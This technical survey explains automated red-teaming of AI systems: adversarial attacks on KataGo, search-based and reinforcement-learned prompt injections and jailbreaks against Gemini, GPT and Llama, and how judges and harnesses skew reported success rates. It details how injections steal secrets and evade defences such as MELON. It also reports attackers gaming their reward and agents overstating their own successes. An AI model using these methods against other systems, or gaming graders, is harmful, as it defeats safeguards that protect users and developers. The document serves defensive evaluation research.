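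KataGo learned to resist particular versions of the ring attack, but changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it was often enough to fool it again. A human who understands one ring attack can defend against practically all of them. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, argues that rings are too rare in self-play for the program to learn them well. On this account, KataGo has many separate flaws, and any one adversary finds one or two and settles on those.

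Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. When a program only plays opponents with the same blind spot, its games are unlikely to expose it. But they did not train a comparable program by another method, so deep learning in general remains a possible cause. They suggest training against populations of varied players, as was done with AlphaStar, or finding ways to generate attacks with less compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders.

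The design of the network may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternates convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, the attack's probability of success was 23.91% against this mixed network and 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. Both networks had learned from human games, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks trained by self-play. The 24 games also came from an existing adversary, and KataGo's early defence had looked excellent on that kind of test, so the result doesn't show how well the mixed network would resist a new adversary.

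### Average strength and worst-case strength

KataGo shows that a system can be very good at its task without being hard to exploit. In Tseng and colleagues' experiments, the transformer and a small convolutional network they trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. But search made KataGo both stronger and harder to exploit, so strength and robustness can improve together. The attacks also depended on the victim staying fixed while the adversary played it hundreds of thousands of times or more.

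In a million games, the adversary also found a weakness that KataGo's own 57 million games had not taught it to avoid. As far as Wang and colleagues know, KataGo's human users had never exploited it in more than three years. This is the best argument from Go for training an attacker, but an attacker can fail even when its target is vulnerable. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did poorly and KataGo looked robust, yet the final adversary later beat all three of those versions of KataGo. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on a poor strategy. In another run, an adversary that started from KataGo's own weights made no visible progress in 50 million training steps.

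Even in Go, the researchers had to be careful about what they rewarded. The adversary that discovered the two-stone trick first learned to drag games out until they hit a limit on the number of moves, when the program scored the unfinished board. At one point 59% of its training games ended this way. The researchers stopped this by giving the adversary a lower reward for such a game than for any ordinary loss.

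These win rates and compute shares don't carry over to language models. Tseng and colleagues argue that because robustness is so hard to achieve in Go, where the rules are fixed and an attacker has few legal moves, it should be even harder in open-ended tasks. That is plausible, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If self-play caused the ring weakness, a language model that learned mainly from human text may have different weaknesses. A developer can also change a language model or block an attacker during an attack, whereas KataGo's weights stayed frozen.

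Experiments in Go also can't show how much a defence would reduce a language model's usefulness. Perfect play in Go would be perfectly robust, so in principle a defender never has to give up playing strength for robustness, whereas making a language model more resistant to attack can also make it refuse harmless requests.

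## Searching for an attack on a fixed target

The adversary that beat KataGo started with random weights and needed about a million games to learn its attack. A capable language model can already write a plausible email or invent a pretext, so it can attack another model without further training. It tries a text, observes how the target responds, and uses the result to choose the next text. Neither model's weights change, so the attack is a search through possible texts with a limited number of queries.

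### The loop behind most attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the search as a loop of four steps:

1. **Propose.** The attacker writes one or more candidate texts.
2. **Score.** It runs them on the target and measures how close each came to the goal.
3. **Select.** It keeps the most promising candidates.
4. **Update.** It changes what the next round will draw on, such as the pool of candidates or the instructions to the model that writes them.

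Human testers and reinforcement learning both follow the same steps, except that reinforcement learning's update changes the attacker's weights. Nasr and colleagues used several versions of this loop to attack 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

If the attacker can read the target's weights, it can calculate which changes to the text should make the desired output more likely. The best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a string of only 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable for language models and recommend searching over ordinary text, which requires access only to the target's output.

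### Independent attempts

The simplest search ignores feedback. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker makes N separate attempts and keeps any that work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

At a success rate of 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance and 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

The attempts can be crude. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that makes random changes to a request, such as altering its capitalisation, until one version works. Shi and colleagues adapted it to steal a passport number from Gemini 2.0. Their starting injection worked in 4% of the conversations they set aside for checking. After 100 steps of randomly dropping vowels and changing capitals, the best version worked in 32%.

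The 87% figure is usually too high, because some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose an attacker averages a 2% success rate per attempt over 100 scenarios, succeeding 20% of the time in ten of them and never in the other 90. With a hundred attempts per scenario, it will almost certainly break those ten and none of the rest, or 10% of the scenarios.

Attempts can also repeat each other. A language model that receives the same instructions 100 times may write 100 versions of one idea, and if the idea is bad, they will probably all fail. In the extreme case, the attacker sends the same text to a target that always gives the same answer, so 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for repetition by counting the distinct responses among the N attempts and dividing by N. In its main tests, the typical result was between 0.97 and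 1.00. This check catches exact repetition, but it misses different wordings of the same idea, and a target can refuse all of them.

Hughes and colleagues found that success grew with the number of attempts roughly according to

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. They used this power law to forecast the results of large attacks from a tenth of the samples. For example, if ten attempts break 20% of scenarios and 100 attempts break 40%, the formula predicts about 59% for 1,000. If all scenarios were equally hard and the attempts independent, 100 attempts would already have broken 89%.

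A mixture of easy and hard scenarios can produce this slower growth, since attacks succeed on the easy ones early and only the hard ones remain. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) accepts that averaging over such a mixture gives a power law or something close to it, but disputes that best-of-N attacks follow a clean power law. A developer who uses the formula to predict the effect of a much larger attack could therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

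### Revising after each answer

An attacker that reads the target's answers can do much better than guess. In one of OpenAI's test puzzles, the attacker has to discover a secret four-digit PIN held by the target. There are 10,000 possible codes, so trying them one by one would take about 5,000 guesses on average. GPT-Red instead used n-ary search, asking questions that divide the remaining codes into several groups. If each answer shows which tenth of the remaining codes contains the PIN, four answers narrow the 10,000 codes to one. The search only works if the answers rule out codes, so it fails against a target that refuses every question.

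Most attacks don't divide so neatly, but a failed attempt can still show what went wrong. The target may mention which sentence looked suspicious, or start the action the attacker wanted and then stop. OpenAI's harness lets the attacker use this information. The attacker writes a draft to a file and calls a tool that runs the target on it. The tool returns what the target did, and can also return comments from judge models and the probabilities the target assigned to its output. The attacker then edits the file and tries again.

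In OpenAI's comparison of independent and sequential attempts, the sequential attacker did better because of this feedback. The task was to make a GPT-5-series model break an instruction from its developer. More queries helped with both methods.

The comparison held the number of queries equal but not the information available to the attacker. An outsider who sees only the target's replies, without the judges' comments or the probabilities, might gain less from working in sequence.

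Repeated trials remain useful even when the attacker revises its message, because a target's answers vary. In another of OpenAI's puzzles, the target has to report the first car make named in a message, and the attacker tries to make it report a later one. GPT-Red wrote a script that tested five versions of its message five times each. Four versions fooled the target every time, and the fifth fooled it only once. With one trial of each, GPT-Red might have picked the weak version.

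### Keeping several drafts alive

An attacker that always revises its latest draft can use all its queries to improve a bad idea. Tree search reduces this risk by developing several drafts at once. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a language model writes several revisions of each remaining draft, and the program discards the weakest before the next round. If TAP keeps four drafts and writes three revisions of each, it tests 12 candidates per round and 60 in five rounds. TAP does not keep running averages for each move, as AlphaGo's search does.

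Branching requires many calls to language models. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared TAP with PAIR, a method that revises one attack in sequence. They used 240 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The table gives the share of requests for which each method obtained harmful output and the average number of calls per request.

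| Target | PAIR | Calls | TAP | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 26 | 60% | 762 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 27 | 66% | 683 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81% | 25 | 88% | 632 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 25 | 5% | 723 |

TAP made at least 25 times as many calls and gained between 0 and 13 percentage points. The test doesn't show whether branching was worth the extra calls, because PAIR might have gained as much from several fresh starts with the same number of calls.

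### Evolution with an archive

Evolutionary search maintains a population of attacks, alters some of them and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues' version uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites to keep the population varied. The algorithm sorts attacks into the cells of a grid, in this case by their length and by how much they differ from other attacks, and keeps only the highest-scoring attack in each cell.

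Suppose a short, blunt injection scores 7 and a long, polite one scores 4. A search that kept only the top scorers would drop the polite one. MAP-Elites keeps both because they belong to different cells, and a later revision of the polite injection may be the one that works.

In each round, the program picks some of these cell winners and some random past attempts. It shows them to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their scores and the target's responses, and asks for something better. Another model scores each attempt from 1 to 10. If attempts were marked only as successes or failures, every failed attempt would get the same score, and Nasr and colleagues point out that the search would then be little better than random.

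They tested the method on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email while an attacker plants text in what it reads. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares the search with a fixed attack template that comes with the benchmark. The models had no added defences, although Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist injections.

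| Target | Scenarios broken by the template | Scenarios broken by the search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never found a successful attack, so they make GPT-5 Mini look easier to attack than it was. Even so, a developer who used only the template would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini was safe in all 80 scenarios.

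The archive may not contribute much to the results. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler evolutionary method with a single pool of attacks. MAP-Elites did better in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

Knowledge of the defence made a clearer difference. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as the result of planted text. With Llama 3.3 behind this defence, the search found successful attacks in 76% of scenarios when the model writing them had no description of MELON. When the researchers gave it one, the model soon found injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

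### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

Shi and colleagues attacked Gemini with four methods, which differ in what the attacker sees and how it improves an injection.

| Method | What the attacker sees | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | Output and probabilities | One model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability of success |
| Beam search | Output and probabilities | The program adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise the probability of success |
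| TAP | Output only | A model branches out from the best injections in ordinary language |
| Linear generation | Output only | A model rewrites successful injections for new situations |

Linear generation needs starting examples from the other methods. It can turn a few successful injections into many thousands, and Google DeepMind used it mainly to produce training data.

In the original version of TAP, a judge model rates how harmful each response is. That works for jailbreaks, since text can be more or less harmful, but an injection either sends out the secret or doesn't. Shi and colleagues found that their judge had trouble ranking failed injections. Gemini would often send the attacker an email with the word "PLACEHOLDER" in place of the passport number, and it wasn't clear whether such an injection was close to working or not worth refining. They replaced the judge's rating with edit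 distance, the number of small changes needed to turn Gemini's output into the output the attacker wanted.

Each injection had to work across many conversations, so the program tested every candidate on a batch of 25 to 50. This is why the query counts are much higher than in AgentDojo. Google DeepMind ran TAP, actor-critic and beam search against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in 12 settings, which varied the type of secret, the format of the injected text and the tool. In every setting, at least one method found an injection that worked in more than 70% of test conversations. Three of the settings show how much the methods differed, with the number of queries in brackets.

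| Setting | TAP | Actor-critic | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport number, email, plain text | 99.8% (2,700) | 66.2% (540) | 74.8% (12,519) |
| Password reset token, email, structured text | 12.4% (4,320) | 64.0% (270) | 86.4% (12,519) |
| Password reset token, calendar, structured text | 99.6% (1,080) | 29.2% (270) | 10.0% (250,375) |

TAP was the strongest method in most settings and never needed more than 4,860 queries, but it did badly in one setting where beam search did well, which is a good reason to run several methods. Doing so is also affordable, since Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash costs the attacker less than $10.

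### Carrying attacks from one search to the next

The searches described so far start from scratch on each new task. Zhou and colleagues built AutoRedTeamer to reuse what has worked before. The system has a library of attack methods and a memory that records how often each method, and each combination of methods, has succeeded and what resources it used. For a new request, a language model looks up similar past cases and chooses which attacks to apply.

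AutoRedTeamer also adds new attacks to its own library. An agent searches for recent papers on jailbreaks, picks promising methods, combines some of their ideas into new methods and writes the code. It then tests each new attack on a few HarmBench requests and revises any that succeeds less than 30% of the time. The library began with four attacks made by people, and the agent added eight, some from published papers and others new, such as attacks based on logic puzzles.

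Against Llama 3.1 70B, Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 75% with only the human-made attacks, 78% with only the agent's and 82% with both. (Their text gives 86% for the full library in one place, but both of their tables give 82%.) Adding the agent's attacks to the human-made ones raised the success rate by seven points. The three-point gap between the two groups is too small to show that the agent's attacks were better, since it would amount to about seven requests out of 240. The agent also had human help, because it drew on methods that people had published.

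Against Llama, the full system did much better than TAP with far fewer calls. It needed 14 per request, plus 82 to build the library, while TAP needed 762. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 5% for TAP. Part of this lead may come from good starting material. One of the four original attacks was a jailbreak template written by an expert. Used alone, without any search, the template succeeded 63% of the time against Llama and 14% against Claude, beating PAIR and TAP on both models.

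### Where search stalls

Nasr and colleagues found that their evolutionary search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Results also varied a lot between runs, and they ran the search only once per scenario. They expect that several runs in parallel would do better. If a run of 200 queries breaks a certain scenario half the time, four separate runs would break it 94% of the time with the same 800 queries. As with single attempts, this holds only if the earlier failures were bad luck, and not if the attacker has no idea how to break the scenario.

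A search can also stall because its score is misleading. The actor-critic attack on Gemini tries to raise the average probability of the tokens in the desired output. Suppose the output has ten tokens, and Gemini gives the first a probability of 0.1% and each of the others 99% once it has written the tokens before them. The average (a geometric mean) is about 50%, which looks promising. But the chance of the whole output is only about 0.09%, because Gemini will almost never write the first token. Shi and colleagues tried several other formulas based on probabilities, and none made the search noticeably more efficient.

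A defence can lower the measured success rate of attacks without making the target much safer. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three search methods, using injections developed on the undefended model and injections developed against the defence itself. In eight of the 24 cases, the injections developed against the defence did worse, even though practising against it should have helped the attacker. The largest gap involved a classifier that checks whether Gemini's response seems to follow instructions in the retrieved text. Actor-critic injections developed on the undefended model got past it in 68.2% of conversations, compared with 5.0% for those developed against it. The defence probably gave the search little useful feedback while remaining vulnerable to attacks developed elsewhere. Developers therefore need to test a defence with attacks that worked on other models as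 well as with a new search.

The strategies an attacker can generate limit what it can find. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues tried other languages, unusual encodings, different file formats and text disguised as system messages. On a quick inspection, the researchers saw no strategy that was completely new to the research literature or the internet.

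## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A red team's judge can be wrong about whether an attack succeeded, unlike the rules of Go, which settle who won. Developers use the judge's verdicts to calculate the attack success rate and, during training, to reward the attacker, so an error affects both. If the judge counts a certain kind of failed attack as a success, the measured success rate rises, the attacker learns to write more attacks of that kind, and a defender trained against that attacker learns to avoid something harmless. If the judge misses a real success, the attacker gets no reward for exploiting that weakness, and the developer may never repair it.

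### Code, classifiers, rubrics and people

Code is the most dependable way to judge an attack when success is a definite event, such as sending a file or deleting a directory. OpenAI uses code to grade many of its direct prompt injections, in which the target must, for example, keep a PIN secret or put text into a fixed format. Michael Sromin, an engineer at Lasso Security, recommends planting an invented secret in the target and searching the output for that exact string, a method he says has "zero judgment error" (TechTalks, *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model*, 2026). It should produce almost no false alarms, but it can miss a secret that the target spells backwards or reveals in pieces. GPT-Red, for example, worked out a PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible codes, so searching the target's answers for the full PIN might have found nothing.

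Code also needs an exact definition of success, and definitions differ. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which people wrote injections against AI agents. An injection won only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. The paper's main results, however, count an injection as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task, even if it failed to complete the user's.

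Code can't determine whether a paragraph is dangerous, but a classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless responses can estimate whether it is. The classifier takes little compute to run, and its score can guide a search for stronger attacks. But it may misjudge responses unlike its training examples, and attackers try to produce unusual responses.

Another option is to have a language model score the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks, using rubrics that measure how close the target's response comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it. Fiction makes the scoring difficult. In one of OpenAI's examples, the attacker tries to get instructions for making a nerve agent by asking for help with a novel about a perfume ingredient of the same name. The judge has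 to work out whether the chemistry in the response would help someone make the real weapon, because a response can look like a laboratory protocol and still be useless for that.

People are the slowest judges, but they can notice problems that the code or the rubric doesn't cover. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand. In their competition, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges ruled on appeals. Appeals mostly correct successful attacks that were marked as failures, since competitors have little reason to contest a win they didn't earn.

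### How small errors add up

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 1% succeed. The judge catches all 100 successes but also mislabels 2% of the 9,900 failures as successes. It therefore reports 298 successes, of which 198, about two thirds, are false. The same judge would be quite accurate on a weak target, as the table shows.

| True success rate | True successes | False successes | Reported rate | Share of reported successes that are false |
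|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 51.0% | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 11.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 3.0% | 66% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 200 | 2.05% | 98% |

As the target improves, the reported rate levels off at 2%, so this judge could not confirm a result like GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate on direct injections. Confirming a rate that low requires a judge that mistakes fewer than one in a thousand failed attacks for successes, which is realistic for code but hard for a classifier or a rubric.

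Repeated attempts inflate the attack success rate further when it is measured as the share of scenarios broken. If the judge mistakes 2% of failed attempts for successes and its errors are independent, the chance that it marks at least one of 100 failed attempts as a success is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. With 100 attempts per scenario, most of the unbroken scenarios would count as broken.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

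true rate = (r − f) / (s − f),

where r is the reported rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of failures it wrongly passes. In the example, (0.0298 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) gives 0.01, as it should. The correction breaks down if the attacker learns to fool the judge, because f then goes up. If f rises from 2% to 10%, the judge reports 1,090 successes. Correcting with the old value of f gives a true rate of 9.1%, although it is still 1%.

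Rechecking the reported successes is more reliable. It takes 298 checks rather than 10,000, and a second judge with the same error rate would leave only about four false successes, provided the two judges didn't tend to make the same mistakes, as similar language models may well do. Rechecking also can't recover successes that the first judge missed, so somebody has to check a sample of the reported failures too.

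Lasso Security measured how accurately attacking agents judge their own success. According to TechTalks, its agents reported 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. Sromin puts the self-reported success rate at about 42% and the true rate at 25%. Those percentages fit a total of roughly 720 attacks, which would mean that the agents counted about 29% of their failed attacks as successes. He recommends using a separate judge that doesn't know which software the attacker was running on.

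### Attacks that fool the judge

An attacker in training can learn to exploit a judge's errors without deliberately looking for them. OpenAI gives an example in which the target's instructions forbid emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. If the target answers in Chinese, the grading code counts the characters as forbidden symbols and records a violation. OpenAI calls these "edge case" prompts and says its attackers often use them. A defender trained on this prompt could learn to refuse a reasonable request.

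OpenAI also collected attacks of this kind into a benchmark it uses to test its models. A higher score may mean that a model follows ambiguous instructions more carefully, or that it has learned how the grader interprets them.

Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem when they used reinforcement learning to attack StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions inside the data it is processing. The attacker was supposed to make the model print a chosen phrase, and its score depended on the probability the model assigned to that phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue a repetition, but showed little about the defence. Against two other defences, the score included the verdict of the classifier from HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues warn that such classifiers are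 also machine-learning models, so an attacker can fool them as it fools the target.

OpenAI applies two filters to jailbreak attempts to prevent this sort of cheating. The first rejects an attack that already contains the forbidden content and asks only for a superficial change. For example, someone who pastes in dangerous instructions and asks for a translation may get a response that scores high on the rubric but tells them nothing important they didn't already know.

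The second filter rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. This steers the attacker away from strange text that might exploit a quirk of the judge, but it also means the attacker gets no reward for finding the odd-looking texts that best-of-N sampling or GCG can produce. Real attackers can use such texts, so a developer needs other tests for them.

Another safeguard is to grade the finished attacker with a different judge from the one used in training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that learned from a language model's verdicts. On the kinds of goals it had trained on, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for an untrained model. On new goals, which detectors from the testing tool garak graded, the rates were 29% and 21%. Both the goals and the judge changed, so the comparison doesn't show how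 much of the original gain came from learning what that judge would mark as a success. The eight-point gain on the new goals is better evidence of skill, because the attacker's training rewards never came from those detectors.

### Why published success rates are hard to compare

In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench, an early attempt at a standard. It gave researchers a common set of harmful requests and a common classifier for comparing attacks, but other sources of variation remained, such as the number of queries each attack makes.

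The success rate a developer reports for a system can depend greatly on how many attempts the attacker gets. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) presents an attacker that revises its attacks over several rounds. In tests on customer-management software, its success rate was about 37% in the first round, over 85% within three rounds and close to 100% after ten.

Even a single paper may use different denominators for its success rates. For one experiment, OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red reports the share of test cases with at least one success, and for another, the average success rate over all attempts. In one challenge of Nasr and colleagues' competition, 0.4% of the submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro got past the MELON defence, but the challenge counts as broken when success is measured by scenario.

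The competition also shows how an average over attempts can mislead. In one challenge, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, but 43.7% succeeded with spotlighting, a defence that uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. The defence may have backfired. But the organisers gave prizes for the shortest successful attack, so a few competitors who had found one could also have raised the average a lot by submitting shorter versions.

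Two tests may also assume different attackers or protect the target differently. OpenAI ran its automated injection exercise without the safeguards that surround its models in products, and says this makes the success rates higher than a real attacker would achieve. Nasr and colleagues caution that their figures for different defences are not necessarily comparable, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. A low attack success rate can also come from a target that has stopped working properly. When Nasr and colleagues put Protect AI's detector in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without the detector.

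The wording of red teamers' instructions may affect the reported success rate. Feffer, Qian and Sinha (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier sets of instructions. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones. The review alone can't establish cause, since teams that write different instructions may also choose different targets, but Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns in simulations with a frontier model as both attacker and target. A definition of harm might make attackers too cautious, or it might just rule out doubtful successes, which would make the lower rate more accurate.

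### The effect of the harness

In *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (August 2026), Underhill reported that an attacker's harness can influence its success as much as its model does. The finding comes from the same Lasso Security study that measured self-grading. Lasso compared deepagents, an open-source harness, with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Five models each attempted 20 missions five times in each harness, making 1,000 attacks in total. The targets were simulated applications in fields such as finance and healthcare. Lasso kept the attackers' instructions and tools the same throughout.

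Averaged over all the models, the two harnesses had almost the same success rate. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had similar totals, but one harness was better for extracting hidden instructions and the other for producing harmful content. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times with deepagents and once with the Claude harness. (Twenty-two successes in 100 attacks would be 22%, whereas Underhill gives about 24%.)

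Kimi's result is weak evidence of its skill as an attacker. The Claude harness uses Anthropic's message format, so Lasso had to translate for the other companies' models, and the translation interrupted Kimi's attacks. They lasted 1.0 turn on average, compared with 14.3 in deepagents. For GPT-5.4, a content filter on the network blocked about 20 attacks from deepagents on four missions but none from the Claude harness on the same missions, because the two harnesses format their requests differently. In a table of success rates, both technical faults would look like differences in ability.

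Lasso gave the attackers only a tool for sending messages to the target, so the study doesn't show how the harnesses compare when agents can also search the web or write files. Lasso also swapped whole harnesses, which makes it hard to tell which part of a harness caused a difference.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the target's harness. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tests coding agents on software projects whose setup instructions contain an attack. The same Claude Opus model detected one version of the attack in all 10 runs in the Claude Code harness but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Claude Code pauses before it executes a command, which gives the model a chance to respond to signs of an attack, while Copilot CLI runs the command and then reports. Copilot CLI did better on another version of the attack because its system prompt emphasises security. Neither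 harness was safer in general, so testing only one version would have misled a developer about the other.

Harnesses may also change how models rank. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses on compliance with banking rules. One Qwen model came first when a reviewer checked its work, with 93.6% of cases correct, and last when it had to search for the relevant policy, with 82.1%. The margins of error overlap, and the evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The test didn't involve attackers, but the same problem could arise when developers rank models by resistance to attack.

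One way to compare models is to run them all in a single harness. This takes fewer runs, but it favours models that suit the harness. A test of Kimi using only the Claude harness would have made it look nearly harmless. Running every model in every harness avoids this bias but takes several times as many runs. Sromin suggests publishing the harness and its version alongside the model's name, changing one component at a time, and reporting losses from translation separately.

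## Training the attacker by reinforcement learning

A search leaves the attacker's weights unchanged, so findings about a target have to be stored in a prompt or an archive. Reinforcement learning (RL) updates the weights, so practising on many goals can make the attacker better at the next one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used RL at DeepMind to train an attacker against a chatbot built from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model.

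"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" (2022) used Gopher as both the attacker and the chatbot under attack. The researchers first prompted the attacker to write half a million questions to ask someone, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive. They then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had drawn offensive replies and trained it further by RL. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. This is 0.7 when r is 50% and 4.6 when r is 99%, so the attacker gets the largest rewards for replies that the classifier rates as almost certainly offensive.

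In the most successful run, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned that the chatbot often answered offensively when asked what it would do if it were invisible. A run with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model produced questions about as difficult and as varied as those written by paid human adversaries. Researchers who train attackers have since mostly tried to get the high success rate without the repetition.

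### One training step

Suppose the target is an assistant that reads web pages, and its weights stay frozen. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The training program gives the attacker a goal, such as making the assistant urge its user to exercise daily when the user asked about something else.
2. The attacker writes an injection, and the program puts it in a web page.
3. The target reads the page and replies to the user.
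4. A judge model answers the question "Does this text urge daily exercise?", and its probability of "yes" becomes the reward.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make well-rewarded attacks more likely.

The exercise goal comes from *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, an OpenAI paper by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024).

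Training on the reward alone could turn the attacker's output into gibberish that happens to work. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the objective as the maximum of

E[ R(y) − β · D(π ‖ π₀) ],

where y is the target's reply, R its reward, π the attacker in training and π₀ the model it started from. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the attacks x that the trained attacker writes. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

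Suppose the starting model writes a certain attack once in a million attempts, and the trained attacker writes it once in a hundred. The natural logarithm of that 10,000-fold increase is 9.2. If the attack earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.46 and the attack is still worth repeating. If β is 0.2, the penalty is 1.84, and training pushes the attacker back towards its starting point.

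### Learning from a group of attempts

A reward of 1 means little unless the algorithm knows what reward to expect. Perez and colleagues used an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a second network to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which several recent attackers use, does without the second network. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

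(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

It then raises the probability of the attacks with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose two attacks in a group of eight succeed and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The table gives the values for other groups of eight.

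| Successes | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

If only one of the eight attacks succeeds, it is strongly reinforced, which helps the attacker learn from rare successes. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing. (The formula gives 0/0, which in practice the program treats as zero.)

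Against a well-defended target, most groups contain no successful attack. If each attack has a 2% chance of success, only 15% of groups of eight will include one that works. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 1% will. At the 2% rate, a group of 64 would include a success 73% of the time, but would take eight times as much compute.

### When almost every attack fails

*Learning to Inject* (2026) calls scarce reward "the central obstacle" to using RL for prompt injection. One remedy is to start with an easier target. For example, the adversary that beat KataGo first played early versions of the program. Another remedy is to attack an easier target alongside the real one.

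Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-RT*, do this with a copy of the target that they have deliberately weakened by fine-tuning it on harmful responses. An attack earns 0 if it fails against the copy, 1 if it works only on the copy, and 2 if it works on both. Suppose eight attacks all fail against the real target but three succeed against the copy. Under GRPO, those three would have an advantage of +1.29 and the rest −0.77, where the real target alone would have given no signal. (Auto-RT itself uses PPO, an older algorithm, but benefits in the same way.)

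The copy has to be weak enough to fail sometimes, yet similar enough to the target for its failures to be informative. Liu and colleagues fine-tune a series of copies on increasing amounts of harmful data. An attack that works on one copy should also work on all the weaker ones. If a weaker copy resists it, the extra fine-tuning has probably damaged the model rather than just weakened its safeguards. For each copy, they measure how often it is the first in the series to fall to an attack that a weaker copy resists, and they choose the last copy before this rate jumps. On the six targets they checked, this choice produced the most successful attackers.

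Fine-tuning a copy requires the target's weights. For two larger models, Liu and colleagues assumed they had no access to the weights and instead weakened the copy by putting harmful examples in its prompt. Auto-RT's success rate was then 14.9% against Llama 3 70B and 14.5% against Qwen 2.5 72B, compared with 5.0% and 4.5% for plain RL.

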